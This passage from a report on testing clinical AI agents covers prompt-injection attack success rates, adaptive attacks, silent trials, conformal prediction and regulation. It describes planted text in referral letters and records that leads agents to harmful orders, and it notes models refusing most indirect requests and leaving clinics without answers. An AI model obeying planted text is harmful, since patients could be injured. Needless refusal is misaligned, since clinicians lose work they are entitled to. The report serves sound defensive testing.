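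Changing the judge matters even more. The usual judge found severe harm in 60% of Qwen-2.5-72B's readable direct cases, and a smaller judge from the same family found none. Human graders seem to agree more often. Two physicians who independently graded 300 answers agreed 97% of the time on whether the harm was severe. A hospital that uses a language model as judge should have clinicians grade a sample of the same answers and count unreadable verdicts separately.

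In July 2026 the developers added a small check of newer models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caused no severe harm in the 64 indirect cases, but they caused severe harm in 62.7% and 70.1% of the direct cases, respectively. Both refused about 80% of the indirect requests, which is safer than following the planted document but leaves the clinic without an answer.

*MPIB* gives the planted document directly to the model, so its rates for indirect injection apply only once a search has retrieved that document. *MPIB* did check that three search programs ranked the document in the top three, but each search covered only ten documents. A hospital's test should run the real search over the real library. If the search retrieves the document in 30% of relevant cases and a quarter of those lead to severe harm, the overall rate of severe harm is 7.5%.

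### How many attacks are enough

Suppose the clinic tries 20 attacks and none succeeds. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true rates are compatible with a result like this. With no successes in *n* attempts, the upper end of the 95% interval is

*p*<sub>max</sub> = *z*² / (*n* + *z*²)

where *z* is 1.96, so *z*² is 3.84. For 20 attempts that gives 3.84 / 23.84, or about 16%. Larger tests narrow the range:

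| Attacks, none successful | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16% |
| 43 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 380 | 1.0% |
| 765 | 0.5% |

These have to be different attacks. Running 20 attacks five times each produces 100 results, but they mostly show how consistently the agent responds to those 20. *Why Trust Your Agent?* replayed the same scenarios against every model, so it also compared its two designs scenario by scenario. The formula also treats the attacks as a random sample of what a real attacker would try, which no test can guarantee, so even 765 failures are evidence only about the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

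Comparing two versions of a system also takes a fairly large number of attacks. Shaw calculates that a test needs 62 attacks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 35%, and smaller differences require more.

A low rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

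1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or 63%. The clinic's 20 failed attacks couldn't rule out a success rate of 16%, and at that rate four attempts have about an even chance of producing at least one success.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If one letter in 200 always works and the other 199 never do, an attacker who sends 200 letters chosen at random has a 63% chance of success, but one who picks a single letter and sends it 200 times has a 0.5% chance. CAISI's result was between these extremes. When it repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts at 57% would have raised it to nearly 100%, so some of the attacks must have kept failing. The formula gives a useful first estimate, but measuring how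 much persistence helps requires repeated attempts on the actual system.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can also learn from their failures, which helps them far more than repetition. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time against CAISI's agent, which ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces.

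The model is old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When the attacks could be revised in response to what the agent did, with up to 64 attempts per task, the rate rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% for the other five. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate on the original attacks, at 0.49%, but more than twice Sonnet 5's rate on the revised ones, so testing with a fixed list of attacks can be badly misleading, even about which model is safer.

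The same test again shows why an agent's actions and answers need separate scores. Revised attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded on 40.57% of tasks with Sonnet 5 and 81.43% with GPT-5.5. Attacks that had to change something in the application succeeded on 7.90% with Sonnet 5 and 28.52% with GPT-5.5. If the clinic's agent writes summaries for a doctor who relies on them, the success rate for changing answers is the relevant one.

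*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports results as the share of scenarios that resist *k* adaptive attempts, meaning that all of the first *k* attempts fail. If an attacker makes 150 attempts at each of 100 scenarios and breaks 30 scenarios, the resistance rate at 150 attempts is 70%. This is easier to interpret than an attack success rate per attempt, which an attacker's many early failures pull down. The hospital does need to state *k*, which should depend on the attack route. A patient talking to a chatbot could make 150 attempts in a weekend, while 150 strange referral letters from one practice would probably attract attention.

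Few hospitals have staff who can write good adaptive attacks. They could start with attacks that have beaten strong models, because these are the most likely to work on other models. In the competition, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. But Dziemian and colleagues have published only 95 attacks, all written for an open model, and none of these worked on the commercial models. They offer to run the larger collection on request. Hospitals are more likely to use an automated attacker or an outside testing firm. Either should attack the finished system with its filters and permissions in place, because changing any of these can make an attack possible or block one.

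After the hospital fixes a weakness, repeating the attack that exposed it shows only whether the fix stops that attack. The testers also need to try a new set of attacks and adapt them to the fixed system.

### Do the attacks have to be clinically plausible?

Some clinicians think much of this testing has too little to do with medicine. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, May 2026) is a scoping review of 33 studies of how medical language models perform on altered, misleading or hostile input. Only 11 studies limited their tests to scenarios that could plausibly come up in routine practice, while 19 used only implausible scenarios and 3 used both. The reviewers conclude that this evidence is too weak to support decisions about deployment.

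Of the 19 implausible studies, 15 were rated that way because of deceptive intent, including the oncology images with hidden instructions and the patient cases with made-up diseases. Deceptive intent is a poor reason to criticise an injection test, because injections are meant to deceive. The reviewers call a scenario plausible if a practising clinician could ask that question in ordinary work, but the person who plants a line in a referral letter isn't the clinician using the agent. By this standard, nearly every realistic injection test would be implausible. Chang and colleagues do accept that stress tests find the worst failures, and they ask for both stress tests and plausible scenarios.

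The review's other criticisms are harder to dismiss. Nearly all the studies asked the model a single, isolated question, whereas a diagnosis develops over days as results come in. Experts took part in 19 of the studies, but only 8 of those used plausible scenarios. A few studies altered the input in ways no clinic would, for example by replacing medical terms with blanks. Test results based on an unrealistic patient record are hard to interpret, with or without an attack. The review excluded studies that tested only summarising, one of the main uses of these systems in hospitals.

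A test attack is realistic if somebody with the stated access could have put that text in that place, and if it would get past the people and filters that see it first. Two physicians rated 100 of *MPIB*'s passages for clinical plausibility, and the average was 4.2 out of 5. A crude command in capital letters is worth testing because it is easy to try, but an agent that resists it may still accept a well-written fake opinion from a consultant.

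Under the review's rules, a false statement in a record counts as plausible if it could come from a patient's faulty memory or a careless handover, and as implausible if its purpose is to deceive. Since the agent reads the same words either way, the clinic can use the false apixaban allergy to test for both everyday errors and attacks. To estimate the effect of everyday errors, it should plant such entries about as often as they occur in its real records, and in the places where staff make mistakes. To test for attacks, it should let someone choose the patient, drug and wording that would do the most damage.

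## Testing on unfamiliar data and deciding to deploy

Most tests on unfamiliar data involve no attacker and measure how well an agent performs when the patients, wording or data differ from what its developers expected. A hospital can start with small edits to cases it already holds and finish with live patients. Each successive method costs more and is closer to real use.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
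|---|---|---|
| Controlled changes to test cases | Answers that depend on wording, a missing value or an irrelevant detail | Any change the testers didn't think of |
| External and later-period validation | Patterns that hold only in the developers' hospitals or years | Peculiarities of the hospital that wants to use the agent |
| Local validation | Unsuitable thresholds, local abbreviations, a different mix of patients | Data that arrive late or not at all |
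| Silent trial | Faults in the live data, new kinds of patient, the number of alarms | Effects on staff and patients |

### Changing one thing at a time

A perturbation test compares an agent's output on a case with its output on a copy that differs in one respect. Some changes shouldn't affect the output. In the invented cardiology clinic, a tester might rewrite the patient's message in slang, change her name or reorder the documents, and the agent should still prepare the same anticoagulant. But if the tester lowers her kidney function far enough, the dose should fall, and if the tester deletes the kidney test, the agent should ask for a new one. A test needs both kinds of change, because an agent that gave everybody the standard dose would pass whenever the output should stay the same.

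A clinician needs to decide which changes should matter. Some versions of the stroke risk scale give women an extra point, so changing the woman to a man could change the right advice, and a different answer wouldn't necessarily show bias. Testers can also overlook clues in the records they edit. If the tester deletes the patient's weight but leaves her height and body mass index, the agent can still calculate the weight. If the test requires it to ask, a sensible answer would be counted as a failure.

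Language models may also answer the same case differently on two runs, so the tester should run the unchanged case twice as well. If the order changes in 6% of cases between identical runs and in 9% after a rewording, the rewording accounts for about 3 percentage points.

### Other hospitals, later years and local patients

Perturbation tests reuse the same patients, so they can't show how a system behaves with a different population. External validation tests the finished system on patients from places or periods whose data wasn't used to build it. Later periods are particularly useful for testing language models, because a model can't have been trained on cases that hadn't yet been written down.

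A good result at one hospital may not carry over to another, even when both are large academic hospitals. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* tested models that predict which emergency patients will come back and need admission. At Weill Cornell in New York, a system based on a language model beat the best conventional model. At Vanderbilt in Tennessee, a simple statistical model that used only coded data did as well as the language model and cost much less to run. The coded data were more informative at Vanderbilt, where models using only those data had an AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.723 at Weill Cornell. A hospital should therefore use its own records to compare an agent with the simplest tool that might do the job.

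A hospital needs to validate a model locally even if the vendor has already adjusted it to that hospital. The four health systems that retrained Epic's second sepsis model still needed very different alarm thresholds, and Wong and colleagues advise every hospital that adopts the model to validate it locally.

The number of patients this takes depends on how rare the important cases are. Suppose the clinic wants to know how often its agent notices a past bleed, and the true figure is about 80%. The 95% margin of error for *n* such patients is roughly

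1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*)

which comes to 10 percentage points for 62 patients. If 5% of referred patients have had a serious bleed, the clinic needs about 1,240 referrals to find that many. It could search old files for them instead, which is much quicker. But bleeds would then be far more common in the test than in the clinic, so the share of correct alarms in the test would be too high, and the clinic would have to recalculate it with the formula for predictive value.

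### A silent trial of a clinical agent

Old records are tidier than live ones because, by the time a researcher extracts them, late laboratory results have arrived and someone may have corrected the diagnosis. In a silent trial, the system runs on current patients' data, but the staff treating them don't see its output. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a silent trial also shows whether the necessary inputs arrive reliably, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical.

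*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of an agent system in Boston. Cancer drugs called immune checkpoint inhibitors can make the immune system attack healthy organs, and clinicians often record this only in the free text of their notes. The system looks for six of these side effects. For each one, it extracts whether it is current or past, how severe it is, whether the clinician attributes it to the drug, and how certain the clinician is. The system ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model since replaced by newer ones, and cost about 2 cents a note.

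The researchers first tested the system on 263 older notes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.92 for current side effects and 0.91 for past ones. A perfect score is 1. From May to July 2025, the system ran silently on 884 new notes, and its F1 fell to 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

| Inflammation of the | Older notes, current | Older notes, past | Silent trial, both |
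|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Liver | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Thyroid | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Skin | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Colon | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Heart muscle | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The size of the fall is uncertain because the two measures differ. The figures for older notes cover only whether the system detected a side effect, and they average its scores for finding one and for recognising that there was none. The silent figures also include severity, cause and certainty. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the decline to new note templates, different ways of writing and a wider range of patients. When assessed on whole notes, the system matched the human reviewers on severity in 62% of cases, cause in 87% and certainty in 83%.

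The score for lung inflammation fell furthest, from one of the best to the worst. It was also the only condition the researchers had used to refine their prompts, using 26 notes that they kept out of the test. The prompts may have fitted the older notes too closely, though with only six conditions this could easily be chance.

Performance also fell in a second silent trial. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional model built to predict whether a child at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London would stay more than three days. The model was right for 88% of patients in testing and 78% of 1,052 admissions during the six-month silent trial in 2024. The error rate almost doubled, from 12% to 22%, although the researchers call the two results consistent.

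Both trials took place in the organisations that had built the systems, so neither shows how well the systems would work elsewhere. A silent trial also can't show what staff would do with the output. Gallifant and colleagues tested that separately with 17 research staff, who reviewed notes with and without the system's suggestions. The suggestions cut the median time per note from 7.1 to 4.0 minutes. Agreement between reviewers on severity rose from 0.22 to 0.85 in one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 in the other, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But the share of correct severity ratings rose from 80% to 84%, which wasn't statistically significant. Some of the new agreement probably came from reviewers accepting the same suggestions, whether or not the suggestions were right.

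Agents that act are harder to try out silently than systems that only extract information. If the clinic's agent asks for a new kidney test during a silent trial, nobody orders it, and the agent never has to deal with the result. The trial therefore tests the agent's first few steps better than its later ones. The hospital also has to redirect everything the agent writes to a copy of the record, or the trial won't be silent. When the agent's order differs from the doctor's, the doctor may have made the mistake, so clinicians should judge both orders without knowing which came from the agent.

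A silent trial can't replace attack tests either, since attackers may not have tried anything while it ran.

After a good silent trial, the hospital can let a few clinicians use the agent. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited release with close monitoring and stopping criteria chosen beforehand. Before the silent trial begins, the hospital should also decide which results would justify deployment. Otherwise it may be tempted to accept whatever score the agent gets.

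### When an agent should decline to answer

No test will include every kind of patient, so an agent also needs a way to give a person the cases it may not be able to handle. The usual method is to score how unfamiliar each new case is. For example, software can turn a referral into the numerical representation of meaning that retrieval uses, then measure its distance from the most similar test cases. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent abstains and a person takes the case.

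A lower threshold prevents more errors but leaves more work for people. In this invented example, the agent makes 60 errors on 1,000 referrals if it answers them all:

| Passed to a person | Answered by the agent | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% |
| The most unusual 100 | 900 | 36 | 4.0% |
| The most unusual 300 | 700 | 21 | 3.0% |
| The most unusual 500 | 500 | 14 | 2.8% |

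The first 100 referrals contained 24 errors, so passing them on was clearly worthwhile, but the last 200 contained only 7. The clinic could reasonably stop at 100 or 300, depending on how serious the errors are and how much time its doctors have. A silent trial is a good time to choose the threshold. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using the silent phase to record how often a model is used on patients it isn't equipped to handle.

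The method works only if the agent gets unusual cases wrong more often than ordinary ones. The agent may easily handle a letter in an odd format but misread a troponin value from the new laboratory test, which looks ordinary but means something different. A planted apixaban allergy also looks ordinary. A hospital should therefore check on its own cases that errors rise with the score before relying on it.

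Another option is to run the agent several times and have it abstain when its answers disagree. This catches some guesses but misses errors the model repeats every time, as in Kim and colleagues' unusual cases.

### Conformal prediction

A threshold chosen by eye has no statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one under certain conditions by letting the system give a set of possible answers instead of a single answer.

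Suppose the clinic's agent sorts referrals into four categories: routine, soon, urgent and emergency. For each referral it also estimates the probability of each category. The clinic takes 99 past referrals whose correct category it knows, and which played no part in building the agent. These are the calibration cases. For each one it calculates a score:

*s* = 1 − (the probability the agent gave to the correct category)

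A high score means that the agent thought the right answer unlikely. The clinic then puts the 99 scores in order. With *n* calibration cases and an error target *α*, the threshold is the score in position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For 99 cases and a target of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

If that score is 0.85, each new patient's set includes every category to which the agent gives a probability of at least 15%. If the agent gives one patient 91% for "soon", her set contains only "soon", and the agent can book the appointment. If it gives another patient 50% for "soon" and 38% for "urgent", his set contains both, and the cardiologist decides.

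The set is guaranteed to contain the correct category at least 90% of the time if new patients resemble the calibration patients. A new patient's score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the calibration patients' scores, and in 90 of those positions it is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the agent's probabilities are badly wrong, although the sets then become larger and less useful.

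But the 10% error rate is an average over all patients. Suppose that out of 100 patients, 60 get a set with one category and 40 get a larger set. All 10 expected errors could fall among the 60 whose appointments the agent books without asking anyone, and it would then be wrong for about one in six of them. The 10% is also an average over possible groups of calibration patients. With only 99 calibration patients, the true error rate is usually within about 6 points of 10%.

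A shift breaks the guarantee because new patients no longer resemble the calibration patients. Suppose 20% of referrals start coming from a children's clinic, and the set misses the right category for 40% of those children. The overall error rate becomes

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16

or 16% instead of 10%. The sets may look no different, so nobody would notice until the correct answers were known. If the clinic knows how its mix of patients has changed, it can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. This doesn't help if it has no such cases, or if the meaning of the data has changed. An attacker breaks the guarantee as well, by choosing input that gives the correct answer a high score.

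Conformal prediction suits tasks with a short list of possible answers. Defining a score is much harder for a free-text note or a chain of thirty tool calls, so the method could protect some of an agent's decisions but not the agent as a whole.

### New tests after changes

A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and documents that was tested. In Gallifant and colleagues' tests on older notes, the full system ran its main steps three times and had another agent settle disagreements. Removing the repeated runs and the extra agent lowered the F1 from 0.92 to 0.78, with the same underlying model. They roughly doubled the running cost, so a hospital could easily remove them to save money.

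| Change | Possible effect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Better or worse on any task, including resistance to attack | All tests, including attacks, and a short silent trial |
| Edited prompt | Fixes one task and damages another | The whole set of test cases |
| New tool or wider permissions | New actions and new routes for planted text | Attack tests and checks of every forbidden outcome |
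| New documents in the library | Different passages reach the model | Cases that depend on retrieval |
| New laboratory test or referral form | Old values or fields mean something else | Local cases with known outcomes |

An update can break some cases even when the overall score rises. If the old version gets 450 of 500 test cases right and the new one gets 455, the update may have fixed 5 cases and broken none, or fixed 35 and broken 30. Clinicians should read every case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

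Kellogg and colleagues note that a vendor may update a model's weights without its users knowing. A hospital would then not know to retest it. The contract should therefore specify the model version and require notice before the vendor changes it. Running a few fixed cases every day would also help reveal an unannounced update, as long as the hospital allows for normal variation between runs.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, generally requires a new submission when a manufacturer makes a significant change. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the exception, a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer states in advance what it will change and how it will assess each change. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. FDA's final guidance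 of August 2025 also covers changes that still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

### Reasons to withdraw an agent

Hospitals have little agreed advice on when to switch an agent off. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, found that researchers widely recommend monitoring but haven't settled which results should prompt action, how often to check, or who is responsible. It cites an analysis that found 84% of implementation frameworks covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

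Some events should stop an agent immediately, even if they happen only once. Examples are an order that reaches the pharmacy without the required signature, the disclosure of another patient's file, or evidence that planted text has changed an action. The hospital should also suspend the agent if its model has changed without notice, because the earlier tests may no longer apply, or if its logs are missing, because nobody can tell what it is doing.

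A single ordinary error isn't enough reason to suspend the agent. Suppose clinicians check 200 of its drafts each month, and 2% of drafts in the silent trial contained a serious error. They should then expect about 4 errors a month. If the hospital suspends the agent at 9 or more, chance alone will trigger a suspension in about one month in 50. If the true error rate doubles to 4%, the rule has a 41% chance of catching the change in any one month and a 79% chance within three. A lower limit would catch it sooner but cause more needless suspensions. The hospital could also begin by removing the agent's permission to prepare orders while letting it continue summarising, rather than switching it off.

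Withdrawing the agent also requires staff who can do the work without it. Kellogg and colleagues warn that people may lose skills they no longer use, which makes a failing model hard to take offline. They suggest that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI.

### Legal requirements in late 2026

Lee and colleagues argued in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025 that existing regulatory frameworks concentrate on bias and normal operating conditions and do not require adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack a system. The main regulatory duties in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom suggest that this claim is largely right for finished clinical products but too broad in general.

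| Rules | Legal duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| US law on internet-connected medical devices | Provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and plan for new weaknesses | March 2023 |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Carry out and document adversarial testing | August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, including most AI medical devices | Test against thresholds set in advance; protect against inputs designed to cause mistakes | August 2, 2027, in the Act as passed |
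| UK medical device regulations | Validate software by current standards; monitor it after sale | Monitoring rules strengthened on June 16, 2025 |

In the United States, the security duty comes from section 524B of the federal law on medical devices, which doesn't mention prompt injection or prescribe an attack test. FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on February 3, 2026, includes a section on security testing. The 2023 version recommended penetration testing, in which experts try to break into the product. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may satisfy the law in another way.

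FDA came closer to the subject in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, FDA tells manufacturers to address risks including data poisoning, performance drift and model evasion, which means input designed to fool a model. Blue Goat Cyber, a security firm, still described the guidance as a draft in October 2026. But FDA's reviewers may expect more than the final rules suggest. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in FDA's security questions about AI devices.

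All of this applies only to software that legally counts as a medical device. Congress has excluded administrative software, as well as decision support that meets certain conditions, such as letting professionals review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 FDA also relaxed its approach to some tools that give a single recommendation, as described in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). An agent that only books appointments would probably fall outside the device rules, but the invented clinic's agent probably wouldn't, because it interprets a heart tracing and the decision-support exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses such signals.

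FDA has little experience of applying these rules to language models. The Congressional Research Service counted about 1,450 authorised AI devices in June 2026, apparently none of which used generative AI. On August 18, FDA published a discussion paper about generative AI devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises the paper's ideas, which include standard tests of clinical knowledge and safety, silent trials, and repeated testing after release. FDA also asks whether agents need extra evaluation. Digital Health Insights quotes FDA's view that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input".

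None of these ideas is a requirement. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper doesn't specify how much testing each level of risk would need. Comments closed on October 19, and FDA received hundreds, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

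One of the paper's questions is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This might work for gradual changes in performance, which monitoring can detect. It is a poor approach to prompt injection, because the first successful attack may harm someone before monitoring detects it.

**European Union.** The AI Act requires developers to adversarially test general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This requirement had been in force for four months when Lee and colleagues' article appeared, so it is a clear exception to their claim. However, it does not apply to the company that turns the model into a clinical agent.

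Article 15 of the Act comes closer to what a hospital needs. It requires high-risk systems to resist errors and faults and, where appropriate, to have measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make the model err, such as planted text. The article doesn't explicitly require an attack test, but it would be hard to show that such measures work without one. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties for products such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028 at the latest. They don't yet apply under either timetable. The EU's existing device rules already require manufacturers to manage information security and validate their software, but don't mention adversarial testing.

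**United Kingdom.** The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has no binding rule that specifically requires attack tests on medical AI. In 2021 it published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices with the FDA and Health Canada. The principles advise developers to follow good security practice, test under clinically relevant conditions and monitor models in use. A voluntary government code on AI security, from January 2025, names indirect prompt injection and calls for security testing before release.

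Lee and colleagues are therefore right about the gap that matters most to a clinic. The law that explicitly requires adversarial testing applies to the underlying model, before anyone has connected it to referral letters, patient files and an ordering system. A hospital that wants adversarial testing of the finished agent must require it in the contract or arrange it itself.
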